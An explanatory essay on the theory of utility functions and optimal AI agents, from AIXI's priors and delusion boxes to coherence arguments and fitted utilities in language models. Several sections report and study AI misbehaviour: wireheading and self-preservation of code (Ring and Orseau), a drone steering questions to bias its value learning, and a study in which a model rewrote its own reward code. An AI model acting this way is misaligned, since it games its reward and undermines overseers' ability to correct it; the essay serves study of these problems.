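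The second example, the dogmatic prior, makes AIXI follow almost any policy the designer chooses. It adds a candidate environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the chosen policy, but gives no reward ever again after the first deviation. Suppose this candidate has 100 times the weight of all the original candidates together. If following the policy is worth 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 under the original candidates, it is still worth 0.2 under the new prior. Deviating is worth at most 1/101, or about 0.01, even if it earns the maximum reward in every original candidate. While the agent follows the policy, the added candidate predicts the same observations as the original ones, so no evidence ever counts against it.

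A poor policy can therefore become permanent. Leike and Hutter describe a prediction task that gives a reward of 1 for each correct answer, and a policy that gets only every third answer right. Under the dogmatic prior for that policy, AIXI would average a reward of 1/3 per step, less than it could get by guessing at random. An agent that maximizes only the next reward avoids this problem in this task, because the threat affects only later rewards.

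A designer who saw the agent keep following this policy couldn't tell whether the cause was the dogmatic prior or a reward for following the policy. The spam filter's decisions were ambiguous in the same way, because they depended only on the product of probabilities and penalties.

The Legg–Hutter measure uses the same kind of weights, so it has the same weakness. Leike and Hutter describe an environment in which the first action determines whether the agent receives a reward of 1 or 0 forever. If this environment has 99.9% of the weight, every policy that starts with the right action scores above 0.999 and every other policy scores below 0.001. With suitable weights, AIXI built for a different prior can score close to zero, and a policy of doing nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

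Admissibility needs no weights, and in Wald's theory it ruled out doubling the instrument's reading. Theorists of AIXI call it Pareto optimality, with environments in place of states. Leike and Hutter prove that it rules out no policy when the set of environments includes every computable one. Suppose a rival policy seems to beat the policy π. At some point the two choose different actions, and some environment gives reward 1 forever after π's choice and 0 forever after the rival's, so π does better there. Leike and Hutter call this a "buddy environment" for π, and every policy has such environments.

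They regard the machines behind their examples as unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Requiring a short translation to and from an agreed reference machine only moves the problem to the choice of that reference machine, and it may not exclude much. If the threat has 100 times the weight of the other candidates, their bound on the translation in one direction is at most 7 bits. In the other direction, the bound grows with the complexity of the chosen policy, which is low for a policy such as doing nothing.

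*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes a more basic objection to the weights. It supports the attempt to connect intelligence with good decisions across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, as a justification for the formula.

More exploration would help an agent discover errors in its prior. Leike and Hutter cite BayesExp, an agent that adds exploration to AIXI. Its average shortfall from the best achievable value eventually shrinks to zero, whichever machine defines the prior. They doubt that this is a good standard, because an agent can meet it by entering a trap, where even the best policy earns very little. BayesExp must also take exploratory actions that, by its own estimates, are very likely to be harmful or dangerous.

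Computing limits add another difficulty. AIXItl is a version of AIXI with limits on program length and computing time. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's thesis, describes a prior that stops AIXItl from taking any action.

These results concern an agent that must cope with every computable environment. If the environment is known, as it was for the can-collecting robot, no prior is needed, and the reward and discount factor determine which policies are best.

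### When the interaction can end

AIXI maximises reward, but a theory of optimal agents could use other utilities. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces the sum of rewards with a utility u(h) for each whole history h of actions and observations. The agent then maximises the expected value of u, and the environment does not need to supply rewards.

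Some utility functions have no optimal policy. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an agent receives 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button at step t. Pressing at step 10 earns 0.9 and pressing at step 100 earns 0.99, so waiting one step longer is always better. Wyeth and Hutter therefore require the utility function to be continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future can change it only slightly.

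Histories that end create another problem. Some of the programs in AIXI's sum eventually stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. As a result, the probabilities of the possible next observations add up to less than 1. Many theorists treat the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies.

Wyeth and Hutter illustrate this with two actions. Action 1 pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but half the time the interaction ends before the payment arrives. The rewards have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Always choosing action 2 is worth

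2 × [½ × ½ + ¼ × ¼ + ⅛ × ⅛ + …] = 2/3,

because the agent has a chance of 1/2 of receiving the first payment, 1/4 of receiving the second, and so on. The agent should choose action 1.

Now subtract 3 from every reward, so that action 1 pays −2 and action 2 pays −1.

| Setting | Always action 1 | Always action 2 | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 2 can end the interaction, original rewards | 1 | 2/3 | Action 1 |
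| Action 2 can end the interaction, 3 subtracted | −2 | −1/3 | Action 2 |
| The interaction never ends, original rewards | 1 | 2 | Action 2 |
| The interaction never ends, 3 subtracted | −2 | −1 | Action 2 |

The formula assigns zero reward to every step after the interaction ends. An early ending therefore lowers the agent's total reward when the remaining rewards would have been positive, and raises it when they would have been negative. In this example, subtracting more than 0.5 from the rewards reverses the choice. The zero point of the reward thus represents how good it is for the interaction to be over, whether or not the designer intended it to. Wyeth and Hutter cite a 2016 paper by Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter, which found suicidal behaviour in agents whose rewards are always negative.

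As with the robot that could finish its job or idle, the shift matters because it changes the utilities of histories of different lengths by different amounts. Subtracting 3 from the utility of every whole history would not change the choice. A designer who uses general utilities therefore has to specify how good each possible ending is, whereas a reward function sets this by default.

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. They suggest treating it as ignorance about what comes next, and explore a rule under which the agent assumes the worst possible continuation. If the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every remaining step. Always choosing action 2 then has a value of 4/3, compared with 1 for action 1. Subtracting 3 from every reward changes these values to −5/3 and −2,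 so action 2 is still better.

Under this rule the zero point no longer matters, but the agent takes a risk it would have avoided if it had treated an ending as death. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. If the agent really can be destroyed, treating its destruction as ignorance would also be a mistake, because its rewards would stop.

### Agents that can alter their own inputs

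A utility over histories can depend only on what the agent has done and observed, but designers usually care about the world beyond its sensors. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) place a "delusion box" between the environment and the agent. At each step the agent can program the box to replace the incoming observation with any other. They compare four agents that have the same structure as AIXI but different utilities.

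| Agent | What its utility rewards | What the box can provide |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in the latest observation | The maximum reward at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show the goal has been reached | The shortest series of such observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Each correct prediction | A series that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out many candidate environments | Nothing that tells it more about the world |

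Ring and Orseau argue that the first three will use the box and that the best knowledge-seeking agent won't use it consistently. For the reinforcement-learning agent, let P be its probability that the box exists, and let r be the average reward per step it can get without the box. Using the box is worth at least P, since the reward is 1 whenever the box works. Not using it is worth at most Pr + (1 − P). Using the box is therefore better whenever P is above 1/(2 − r). An agent that can earn 0.8 per step without the box should use it once P exceeds about 83%.

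The word "delusion" can mislead here, because the reinforcement-learning agent need not make any false prediction about the world and can leave the rest of its observations intact. It uses the box because its utility depends on the reward signal, and the box is the best way to raise that signal. The failure comes from the difference between the signal and what the designer wanted, as in the reward hacking of current systems.

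In a second model, the environment can also rewrite the agent's code. Ring and Orseau consider a simple case in which the only danger is replacement by a program that sets the box to give no reward. The original agent can get the maximum reward forever as long as its code survives, so its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code.

They argue for most of these claims without fully proving them. They also conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general AI because it behaves as designed. That recommendation is hard to accept for most purposes. A designer who wants a clean office has little use for an agent that seeks surprising observations regardless of whether the office is clean.

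### Utilities over a learned model

People can care about things they can't see. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) gives the example of his dogs. He can't see them but is confident they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges how happy they are from his mental model of the house. He would avoid a delusion about them because it would make him worse at looking after them.

He proposes to build agents the same way. The agent learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then computes utility from the state of the world in that model. In one of his examples, the agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts the position of a switch, which stays the same for four steps and is then reset at random. The agent sees the position on a display, which it can overwrite. During training, it can overwrite the display for a step or two, see the old value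 return, and so learn that the switch and the display are separate.

An agent that watches the display is certain of the switch's position on three steps out of four and has to guess on the fourth. Its average utility is (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it keeps overwriting the display, it loses track of the switch and can only guess.

| What the utility depends on | Average if the agent watches | Average if it overwrites the display |
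|---|---|---|
| The display matching the prediction | 0.875 | 1 |
| The switch matching the prediction, according to the learned model | 0.875 | 0.5 |

The agent should overwrite the display under the first utility and leave it alone under the second. If the switch followed a fixed pattern, an agent that had learned the pattern would no longer need the display, so it would neither gain nor lose anything by overwriting it.

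Hibbard supports his proposal with two examples of this kind, not a general proof. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a more general version of the argument. It defines a class of utilities that depend only on the inner state of the world and not on how the agent has altered its inputs. An agent with such a utility has no incentive to deceive itself, whereas a utility that depends on the altered reward gives the agent that incentive. The paper reports that Hibbard considers his own utilities different in spirit from this class.

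Hibbard also proves that an agent will not replace its utility function with one that is easier to maximize, because it judges the replacement by the function it has now. His proof assumes a constant discount factor and an agent that changes itself only for a strict gain. It also assumes that the environment can't read or change the agent's program, which excludes Ring and Orseau's second model.

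The proposal still needs an accurate model. Hibbard answers in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that inaccurate models cause simpler disasters anyway. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves. This is true, but an agent's model can be accurate enough to avoid such accidents and still misrepresent what the designer cares about.

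A designer also has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard proposes writing a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", and having the agent find the part of its model that matches. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps looking. He accepts that the method can't work in an environment the designer knows nothing about, but he expects designers to know enough about the physical world.

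### When the agent's concepts change

An agent may find something that fits the description and later adopt a better model in which that thing no longer exists. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology is the set of states and objects in an agent's model. He imagines an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature, and whose utility function is defined in terms of how atoms move in classical physics. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms, and the old utility function would then not assign a number to anything in it.

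AIXI avoids the crisis because its utility function depends only on its inputs, which stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the reward signal is only a proxy for the changes in the world that the designer wants. He instead looks for a way to translate a utility function from the old model to the new one.

His example is an agent whose goal is to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent's first model of the corridor has four positions in a row. The agent can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions.

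De Blanc's method gives each new position a probability of corresponding to each old one, and each old position a probability of corresponding to each new one. It chooses the probabilities so that either model can imitate the other as closely as possible, both in what the agent sees and in how its moves change its position. He found these correspondences with a simple search, taking the best of ten runs:

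| New position | Corresponding old position |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 (middle) | 2 or 3, with a probability of about 50% each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The utility of a new position is the average utility of the old positions it might correspond to. The right end therefore keeps a utility of 1 and every other position gets 0, which is what most people would expect. If the goal had been to stand in the old third position, the new fourth position would get a utility of 1 and the middle position about 0.5.

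The method can't recover a distinction that the designer never made. "Stand at the right end" and "stand three steps from the left end" describe the same position in the old corridor, but positions 5 and 4 in the new one. De Blanc admits that position 4, one step short of the right end, is just about plausible. The method picks the right end because of how the two models match, but that match isn't evidence of which description the designer had in mind. Savage's small worlds have a similar weakness, because they can also lump different consequences together.

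De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and it becomes impractical when there are many. He leaves open what to do when the agent's sensors change or when the two models divide time differently. An agent that replaces a model based on atoms with one based on quantum physics would need a much more powerful method. De Blanc suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.

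### Agents that are unsure of their utility

If the designer's words could mean either of two things, an agent could take both meanings into account. In 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed agents that assign a probability to each utility function in a pool and update these probabilities as they gather evidence. Such an agent maximises the average utility, weighting each function by the probability it would have after each possible history.

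Asking questions is worthwhile because the agent judges its later actions by the probabilities it will have then. The blog post *value learners and wireheading* uses the example of a drone that delivers sandwiches. Suppose the drone assigns a 60% probability to the customer wanting ham and 40% to cheese, and the right sandwich is worth 1. Delivering ham without asking is worth 0.6. Asking first takes time, which reduces the value by 0.1. If the drone judges its later actions by its current probabilities, ham looks best whatever the answer, so asking is worth only 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. If it uses the probabilities it will have after the answer, asking is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

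The same detail raises a concern about self-deception, because the agent might try to acquire a utility that is easy to satisfy. According to the post, however, the change in utility is an abstract process, not a physical one. The designer specifies in advance which actions and observations count as evidence, so the drone gains nothing by overwriting the answer stored in its memory.

The drone may still gain by influencing the evidence. Suppose fetching cheese reduces utility by a further 0.3. An honest question is then worth 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.78. If the drone can phrase the question so that everyone answers "ham", and its rule treats every answer as true, the leading question is worth 0.9. If the rule treats a forced answer as carrying no information, the probabilities stay at 60% and 40%, and the leading question is worth only 0.5. The protection therefore depends on the designer knowing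 every way the drone could influence an answer.

*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) works out when certain types of agents have a motive to manipulate the process by which they learn values. It also gives an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids the problem.

Averaging several utility functions also requires a common scale, as averaging across raters did. If the designer doubled all the numbers in the cheese function, delivering cheese without asking would be worth 0.8 and the drone would prefer it to ham. Dewey's proposal reduces the harm from committing to one wrong utility function, but the designer must still supply the candidate functions, their relative scales and a rule for what counts as evidence about them.

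### Bounded optimality

All the agents so far can calculate without limit. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has long argued for a standard that accounts for limited computing power, which he calls bounded optimality. He and Devika Subramanian defined it formally in 1995. Given a machine M, a set of environments E and a utility function U, the bounded-optimal program is the one with the highest expected utility in E among all the programs M can run.

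The standard applies to the whole program rather than to each decision. A program that searches for the perfect action may be a poor choice if the situation has changed by the time it finishes. Since M can hold only a finite number of programs, at least one is the best M can run. AIXI has no such guarantee, because no machine can run it. Hibbard judged in 2011 that even approximations to AIXI needed too much computing power for real agents, and thought it would be interesting to combine this type of theory with work on limited knowledge and resources.

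Suppose a mail filter has 100 seconds to process 100 messages. One program takes a second per message and misfiles 5% of them. Another takes three seconds per message and misfiles only 1% of the 33 it has time to sort, leaving 67 unsorted. If a misfiled message and an unsorted one each have a cost of 1, the fast program's total cost is 5 and the slow one's is about 67, so the fast program is better. If the cost of a misfiled message is 20 instead, with the same machine, the same messages and the same cost for an unsorted one, the totals are 100 for the fast program and about 74 for the slow one, so the slow program is better.

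Bounded optimality thus changes which programs are compared, but it still takes the utility function as given. It also needs probabilities for the environments in E, so a bad prior can still make a poor program count as optimal. If every outcome has the same utility, every program that fits on the machine is bounded-optimal, including one that never sorts a message.

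## Must a capable agent have a utility function?

People can judge an agent by a utility function without building that function into it. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without representing how good 20 degrees is. Many writers on AI still expect capable systems to behave as though they had utility functions, because inconsistent choices can make an agent lose things it wants.

### Paying to go in a circle

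Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on risks from AI, presents this argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Take a customer who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The customer holds a slice of mushroom and will pay a cent for any swap to a slice they like better. (Yudkowsky charges only for the first swap.)

| Swap | Slice afterwards | Total paid |
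|---|---|---|
| None yet | Mushroom | 0 cents |
| Mushroom for pineapple | Pineapple | 1 cent |
| Pineapple for onion | Onion | 2 cents |
| Onion for mushroom | Mushroom | 3 cents |

The customer ends up with the slice they started with and three cents less. Philosophers call this a money pump. The customer's strategy is dominated, because refusing every swap would have left them with more money and the same pizza. No utility function fits these preferences, because onion would need a higher utility than pineapple, pineapple a higher utility than mushroom, and mushroom a higher utility than onion.

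Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to trade-offs. Suppose a hospital administrator wants only to save as many lives as possible with a fixed budget. If the administrator pays $1 million for a transplant that saves one life and turns down ten $100,000 dialysis machines that would save three lives each, the same money could have saved 30 people. If no other way of spending the budget would save more lives, the administrator's choices fit a constant price per life, apart from options too large for the budget. The administrator need not have any price in mind. If the administrator accepts every option below $500,000 per life and refuses every option above $600,000, and there are none in between, any price between those two figures fits the choices.

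Yudkowsky's example for gambles is a version of Allais's choices. Most people prefer a sure $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first one preceded by a coin toss that ends the game half the time. Suppose a switch, initially set to the sure $1 million, determines which option they get. Before the toss, these people will pay a cent to switch to the $5 million gamble. If the toss lets them play, they will pay another cent to switch back.

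People who know the offers in advance can avoid both losses. The pizza customer can foresee that taking the onion slice would lead to paying for mushroom again. If refusing an offer ends the trading, they will stop at pineapple, having paid one cent for a slice they prefer to the original. Someone who foresees that they would move the switch back will leave it alone. Yudkowsky calls his examples intuitive arguments, not proofs, and refers readers to Wald's complete class theorem for the real argument. In 2022, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published a book of money-pump arguments for the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, meant to work even against agents who know every trade in advance.

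Yudkowsky concludes that if people can't spot a very capable system wasting things it wants, its outward behaviour will look to them at least approximately like that of an expected utility maximiser.

### A utility function that fits everything

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected in 2018 that this conclusion predicts nothing. If utilities can apply to whole histories, any behaviour fits some utility function, just as any policy is optimal under some reward. The pizza customer might want pineapple at noon, onion at one o'clock and mushroom at two, and think the variety is worth three cents. Katja Grace gives a more familiar example in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). A traveller who flies out and back ends up where they started with less money, but doesn't feel cheated.

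Even a robot that twitches at random maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to those twitches and 0 to any other behaviour. Such a robot has no reason to gather resources or to resist being switched off. So we can't infer that a system will do either just because it maximises some expected utility.

Few critics dispute Shah's logic. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts it as technically sound but argues that Shah overlooks an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace argues that coherence still acts as a force towards goal-directed behaviour. One possible connection is simplicity. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 yes-or-no choices. Listing them takes 1,000 bits, and a utility function built from that list takes about as many and doesn't predict the next choice. But if "more cans is better" accounts for nearly all the choices, it describes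 them much more briefly than the list does and also predicts what the robot will do in a new office. A utility function is informative to the extent that it compresses behaviour in this way.

Other defenders answer that training excludes the strange utility functions. Reinforcement learning usually scores a system by the results it achieves, so going round in circles lowers its score, and training would remove a preference for circling. This is a good reply for systems trained on outcomes, but it relies on a prediction about training that doesn't follow from the theorems. Shah thinks people are likely to build goal-directed systems, and objects only to deriving this from the mathematics of coherence.

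### Incomplete preferences and a rule about the past

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley made a different objection to the argument in *There are no coherence theorems*. He points out that the theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage don't mention dominated strategies. The complete class theorem does, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Agents with incomplete preferences can't be represented as maximising expected utility, so anyone making the argument needs a separate reason to think that capable agents will have complete preferences.

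Thornley describes a person choosing between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, who prefers neither even if someone adds a dollar to the egg. He calls this a preferential gap, which, like Chang's cases of parity, is different from indifference.

A gap seems to make a money pump possible. Suppose the person has the egg and a dollar. They can swap both for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone.

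| First choice | Second choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the egg and the dollar | None | Egg and dollar |
| Swap for the album | Keep the album | Album |
| Swap for the album | Swap for the egg | Egg |

Neither swap goes against the person's preferences, but someone who makes both loses a dollar for nothing. Thornley's remedy is never to choose an option worse than one you have already turned down. After the first swap, the person has turned down the egg plus the dollar. The egg alone is worse than that, so they keep the album. They don't prefer the egg to the album, so they lose nothing by following the rule.

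Thornley concludes that an agent with foresight and transitive strict preferences can always follow the rule without acting against its preferences, and that the rule protects it from every money pump aimed at incompleteness. The rule would make the agent act against its preferences if, at the second stage, it forbade option B for being worse than an earlier option A and left only option C, which is worse than B. But if strict preferences are transitive, C is also worse than A, so everything at the second stage is worse than A. An agent that could see the offers coming would have taken A at the first stage.

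*Let's look for coherence theorems* supports his general point. It gives a more precise version of the claim that only expected utility maximisers avoid dominated strategies, and proves that version false in general.

John Wentworth and David Lorell replied in 2023 that agents with gaps in their preferences would often have reason to commit in advance to more complete ones. For example, suppose an agent has two utility functions and accepts a change only if it lowers neither. The agent will receive one of two offers, each equally likely.

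| Offer | Change in first utility | Change in second utility |
|---|---|---|
| X | +3 | −1 |
| Y | −1 | +3 |

If the agent waits to see which offer comes up, it refuses either one and gains nothing. A plan to accept whichever comes up has an expected gain of ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1 on both utility functions. Always refusing is therefore dominated, although each refusal looked reasonable. No weighting of the two utilities makes it best to refuse both offers. With equal weights, it is best to accept whichever offer comes up, and with more than three-quarters of the weight on the first utility, it is best to accept only X.

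This is Wald's result with the agent's utility functions in place of states of the world. It weakens Thornley's conclusion, because an agent that plans ahead will act like a maximiser of some weighted sum of those functions. Thornley is still right that the agent's preferences don't determine the weights, so an observer who knew all of its preferences could not predict whether it would accept Y. He has since proposed using gaps in preferences deliberately, by training agents that have no preference between being shut down sooner and later.

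### Is it worth being impossible to exploit?

In 2023, the philosopher Adam Bales examined what the argument implies for AI systems about as capable as people. He finds that no money pump supports one of the axioms, continuity. Suppose an agent won't accept any risk of a particular disaster, however small, in exchange for an ordinary benefit. It will pay a cent to remove a 10% risk of the disaster, and also to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. That may be unwise, but the agent gets something it wants for each cent, so it doesn't suffer a guaranteed loss.

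Bales also doubts that developers would need to remove every possible money pump. An inconsistency costs an agent money only if someone else knows about it, wants to exploit it and has the right goods to offer. Fraudsters usually rely on false information and powerful buyers on their bargaining position, and both methods work just as well on an agent with perfectly consistent preferences. Making a system fully consistent would also take effort that could instead improve, for example, its knowledge of finance. Exactly maximising expected utility over a detailed description of the world takes more computing than any machine could do.

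Companies seem to tolerate some inconsistency. Suppose a board has three directors. Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each director's preferences can be transitive, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Many successful companies decide by majority vote anyway. This is fairly weak evidence, because a board that paid every month to reverse the previous month's decision would soon change its procedure.

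That response is close to Bales's conclusion. He expects AI systems to face pressure to come closer to maximising expected utility, mainly in situations that they meet often and in which others could exploit them. Like Shah, he adds that we can't predict what even a perfect maximiser will do until we know something about its utility function. Yudkowsky's version of the argument avoids some of these objections because it concerns only inconsistencies that people could notice, but a system whose mistakes we can't detect may still have almost any goal.

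### Bargaining between agents

Money pumps involve one agent and a series of offers, but when several agents have to agree, a utility function may not be enough to determine what each should do. The blogger Dacyn makes this objection in *Conceptual problems with utility functions* (2018), using the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum, such as $10, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the proposal is rejected, neither player gets anything. Every division is Pareto optimal, meaning that neither player could get more without the other getting less.

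Dacyn considers it meaningless to ask what two "perfectly rational" players would do. Real people use ideas of fairness to decide. If we add fairness to their utility functions, the money no longer describes the game's payoffs, and the same question can arise about the new utilities. Dacyn therefore thinks that values are part of how an agent decides, and that a function that ranks outcomes can't contain all of them.

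One commenter replied that the difficulty arises because each player's best strategy depends on the other's, and has nothing to do with utility functions. In game theory, the first player's best offer is one cent if the second will accept any positive amount, but $4 if the first knows that the second refuses anything less. The players may care only about money in both cases, but the second player gets $3.99 more by having a policy of refusing offers below $4.

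Formal theories of bargaining have the same gap. Suppose Ann and Ben must agree on how to divide $10 or get nothing. Ann's utility is proportional to the money she receives, and Ben's is the square root of the money he receives. John Nash's solution maximises the product of their gains, √b × (10 − b), where b is Ben's share, so Ben gets $3.33. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both players the same fraction of their maximum possible utility, so Ben gets $3.82. Both rules use only the players' utilities, and both divisions are Pareto optimal, so Ann and Ben need some further reason to adopt one rule, as Dacyn claimed. This shows that an agent needs more than a utility function when it deals with others, but it is no evidence that the agent lacks one.

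### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

Developers train many systems to maximise reward, so it may seem obvious that a trained system's utility function is its reward function. Alexander Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that this is a mistake. In a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, an agent in state s takes action a and goes on to collect a return G. Training then changes the agent's parameters by

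η × G × (the gradient of log π(a|s)),

where η is a small step size and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to that action. A high return makes the action more likely next time. Reward therefore determines how much the policy changes, but when the agent later chooses an action, it usually receives only the state as input. Turner concludes that reward shapes a policy without necessarily becoming what the policy aims at.

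In an experiment published in 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play a video game, rewarding it for reaching a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It still played competently, but its behaviour fitted the goal of going right better than the goal of getting the coin.

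One objection is that longer and more varied training would remove such errors, because any goal other than reward eventually scores worse. This pressure depends on how often the goals conflict. If the coin is at the right-hand end in 99% of levels, an agent that always runs right loses at most 1% of the available reward, so training has little error to correct.

A more serious objection is that some systems do represent reward. AIXI chooses actions by predicting the rewards that will follow, and planning programs can do the same on a smaller scale. Language models are trained on text about reinforcement learning and can often work out how a task will be scored. In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that it could cheat on in increasingly serious ways, then gave it access to the code that computed its own reward. It altered that code in 45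 of 32,768 attempts, although they had never trained it to do so. The rate is very low and the model is now old, but METR similarly found that the agents in the 2026 attack seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test would score them.

Turner's distinction holds despite these objections, because he didn't claim that reward can never become a goal. The distinction implies that a developer can't learn what a system aims at by reading the reward function. The developer has to test the system in situations where pursuing the reward and pursuing other plausible goals would lead to different behavior, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin.

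### Utilities fitted to language models

Researchers can also look for a utility function directly in a system's choices. In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues presented language models with pairs drawn from 500 written descriptions of outcomes and asked which they preferred. They repeated each question several times, in both orders, and fitted a random utility model in which each outcome has a mean utility μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing A over B is then

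Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's mean is 1 higher and both variances are 1, the model should choose A about 76% of the time.

The fit improved as models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes formed a cycle like the pizza customer's. Choosing at random between each pair would produce cycles 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was also closer to the expected utility of its outcomes. When the researchers asked questions without listing options, the largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

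Some of the fitted values were disturbing. The researchers calculated that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Its developers presumably did not intend this preference, and it would not have appeared in the model's answer to a direct question.

These results are good evidence that the models' answers have a structure random answers would lack, but weaker evidence that the models have utility functions in the sense the money-pump argument needs. If a model always picks whichever option comes first, averaging over both orders gives 50%, which the fitted function treats as indifference. Because each question forces a choice, the method also can't distinguish indifference from a preferential gap. It would help to apply Thornley's test by adding a small benefit to one option and seeing whether the 50% changes.

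Other researchers have questioned how stable such answers are. In 2025, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell tested the cultural attitudes of language models and found that the models' stated preferences varied a great deal with the format of the question. They also found that a model's answers on some cultural dimensions poorly predicted its answers on others, and warned that small changes in method could produce very different conclusions. A figure such as ten lives for one may therefore describe only a model's answers to one kind of question. People's answers also depend on the form of the question, as preference reversals show.

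The models in these surveys also had nothing at stake. A better test would give a system a budget and a long task, then check whether its fitted utilities predict how it spends the money.

### Expectations in place of costs

Some theories explain purposeful behaviour without giving the agent a utility or cost function. In 2012 the neuroscientist Karl Friston, with Spyridon Samothrakis and Read Montague, proposed treating control as inference. In their theory, active inference, an agent starts with expectations about the states it will be in and acts to fulfil those expectations. A person expects to have a body temperature of about 37 degrees, so when it starts to fall, they put on a coat. The agent tries to avoid surprise, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened (its log loss).

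Critics reply that these expectations are a utility function under another name. Take any utility function u over a finite set of outcomes, and let the prior probability of each outcome x be

p(x) = exp(u(x)) / [the sum of exp(u) over all outcomes].

The surprise of an outcome, −log p(x), is then −u(x) plus a constant, so minimising expected surprise leads to the same choices as maximising expected utility. The conversion works in both directions. Friston and colleagues say much the same when they describe reward and cost functions as absorbed into prior beliefs.

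Later versions of active inference are harder to translate because they include a KL divergence term, which measures how far the predicted distribution of outcomes is from the one the agent expects. Suppose an agent expects to be warm with 90% probability and cold with 10%, and can choose between two heaters.

| Heater | Expected surprise | KL divergence from expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Always works | 0.11 | 0.11 |
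| Works 90% of the time | 0.33 | 0 |

An agent that minimises expected surprise picks the reliable heater. If it minimises only the divergence, it picks the unreliable one, because that matches its expectations exactly. The agent then prefers a gamble between warm and cold to either outcome for certain, so it violates the independence axiom and no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function fits it. (The full theory adds other terms, which make no difference here if the agent can always tell whether it is warm.)

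So the critics are right about the simpler version and only partly right about the later ones. In both, the designer still has to decide whether the agent expects to be warm 90% or 99% of the time, and that number functions as a penalty for being cold.

### Agents that set their own goals

The theories so far take the agent's goals as fixed. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) asks how an agent could choose its own. He describes an agent that makes decisions at two levels. At the lower level, it has a goal, such as the exit of a maze, and gets a reward of 1 for being there. At the higher level, it chooses which goal to pursue next, using a "subjective function" that depends on the agent's own state as well as its surroundings.

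An agent that chose goals by their expected reward would keep choosing the nearest easy one. Gershman's main example of a subjective function is instead expected prediction error, the discounted sum of future differences between the reward the agent gets and the reward it predicted. As with the shaping bonuses, the terms in the middle cancel, which leaves

U = V − V̂,

where V is the true value of pursuing the goal and V̂ is the agent's current estimate of it. A goal attracts the agent when the agent will do better at it than it expects. Gershman also allows a mixture, αV + (1 − α)U, in which α sets how much the value itself counts. The last column below uses α = 0.2.

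| Goal | True value V | Estimate V̂ | Prediction error U | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A maze the agent has mastered | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.18 |
| A maze it could learn | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.44 |
| A maze with no way out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent chooses the maze it could learn. After it learns that maze, the estimate rises to 0.6 and the mixture falls to 0.12, so the agent moves on. It gains nothing by deciding that every state is rewarding, because its estimates would adjust to match and the prediction error would fall to zero.

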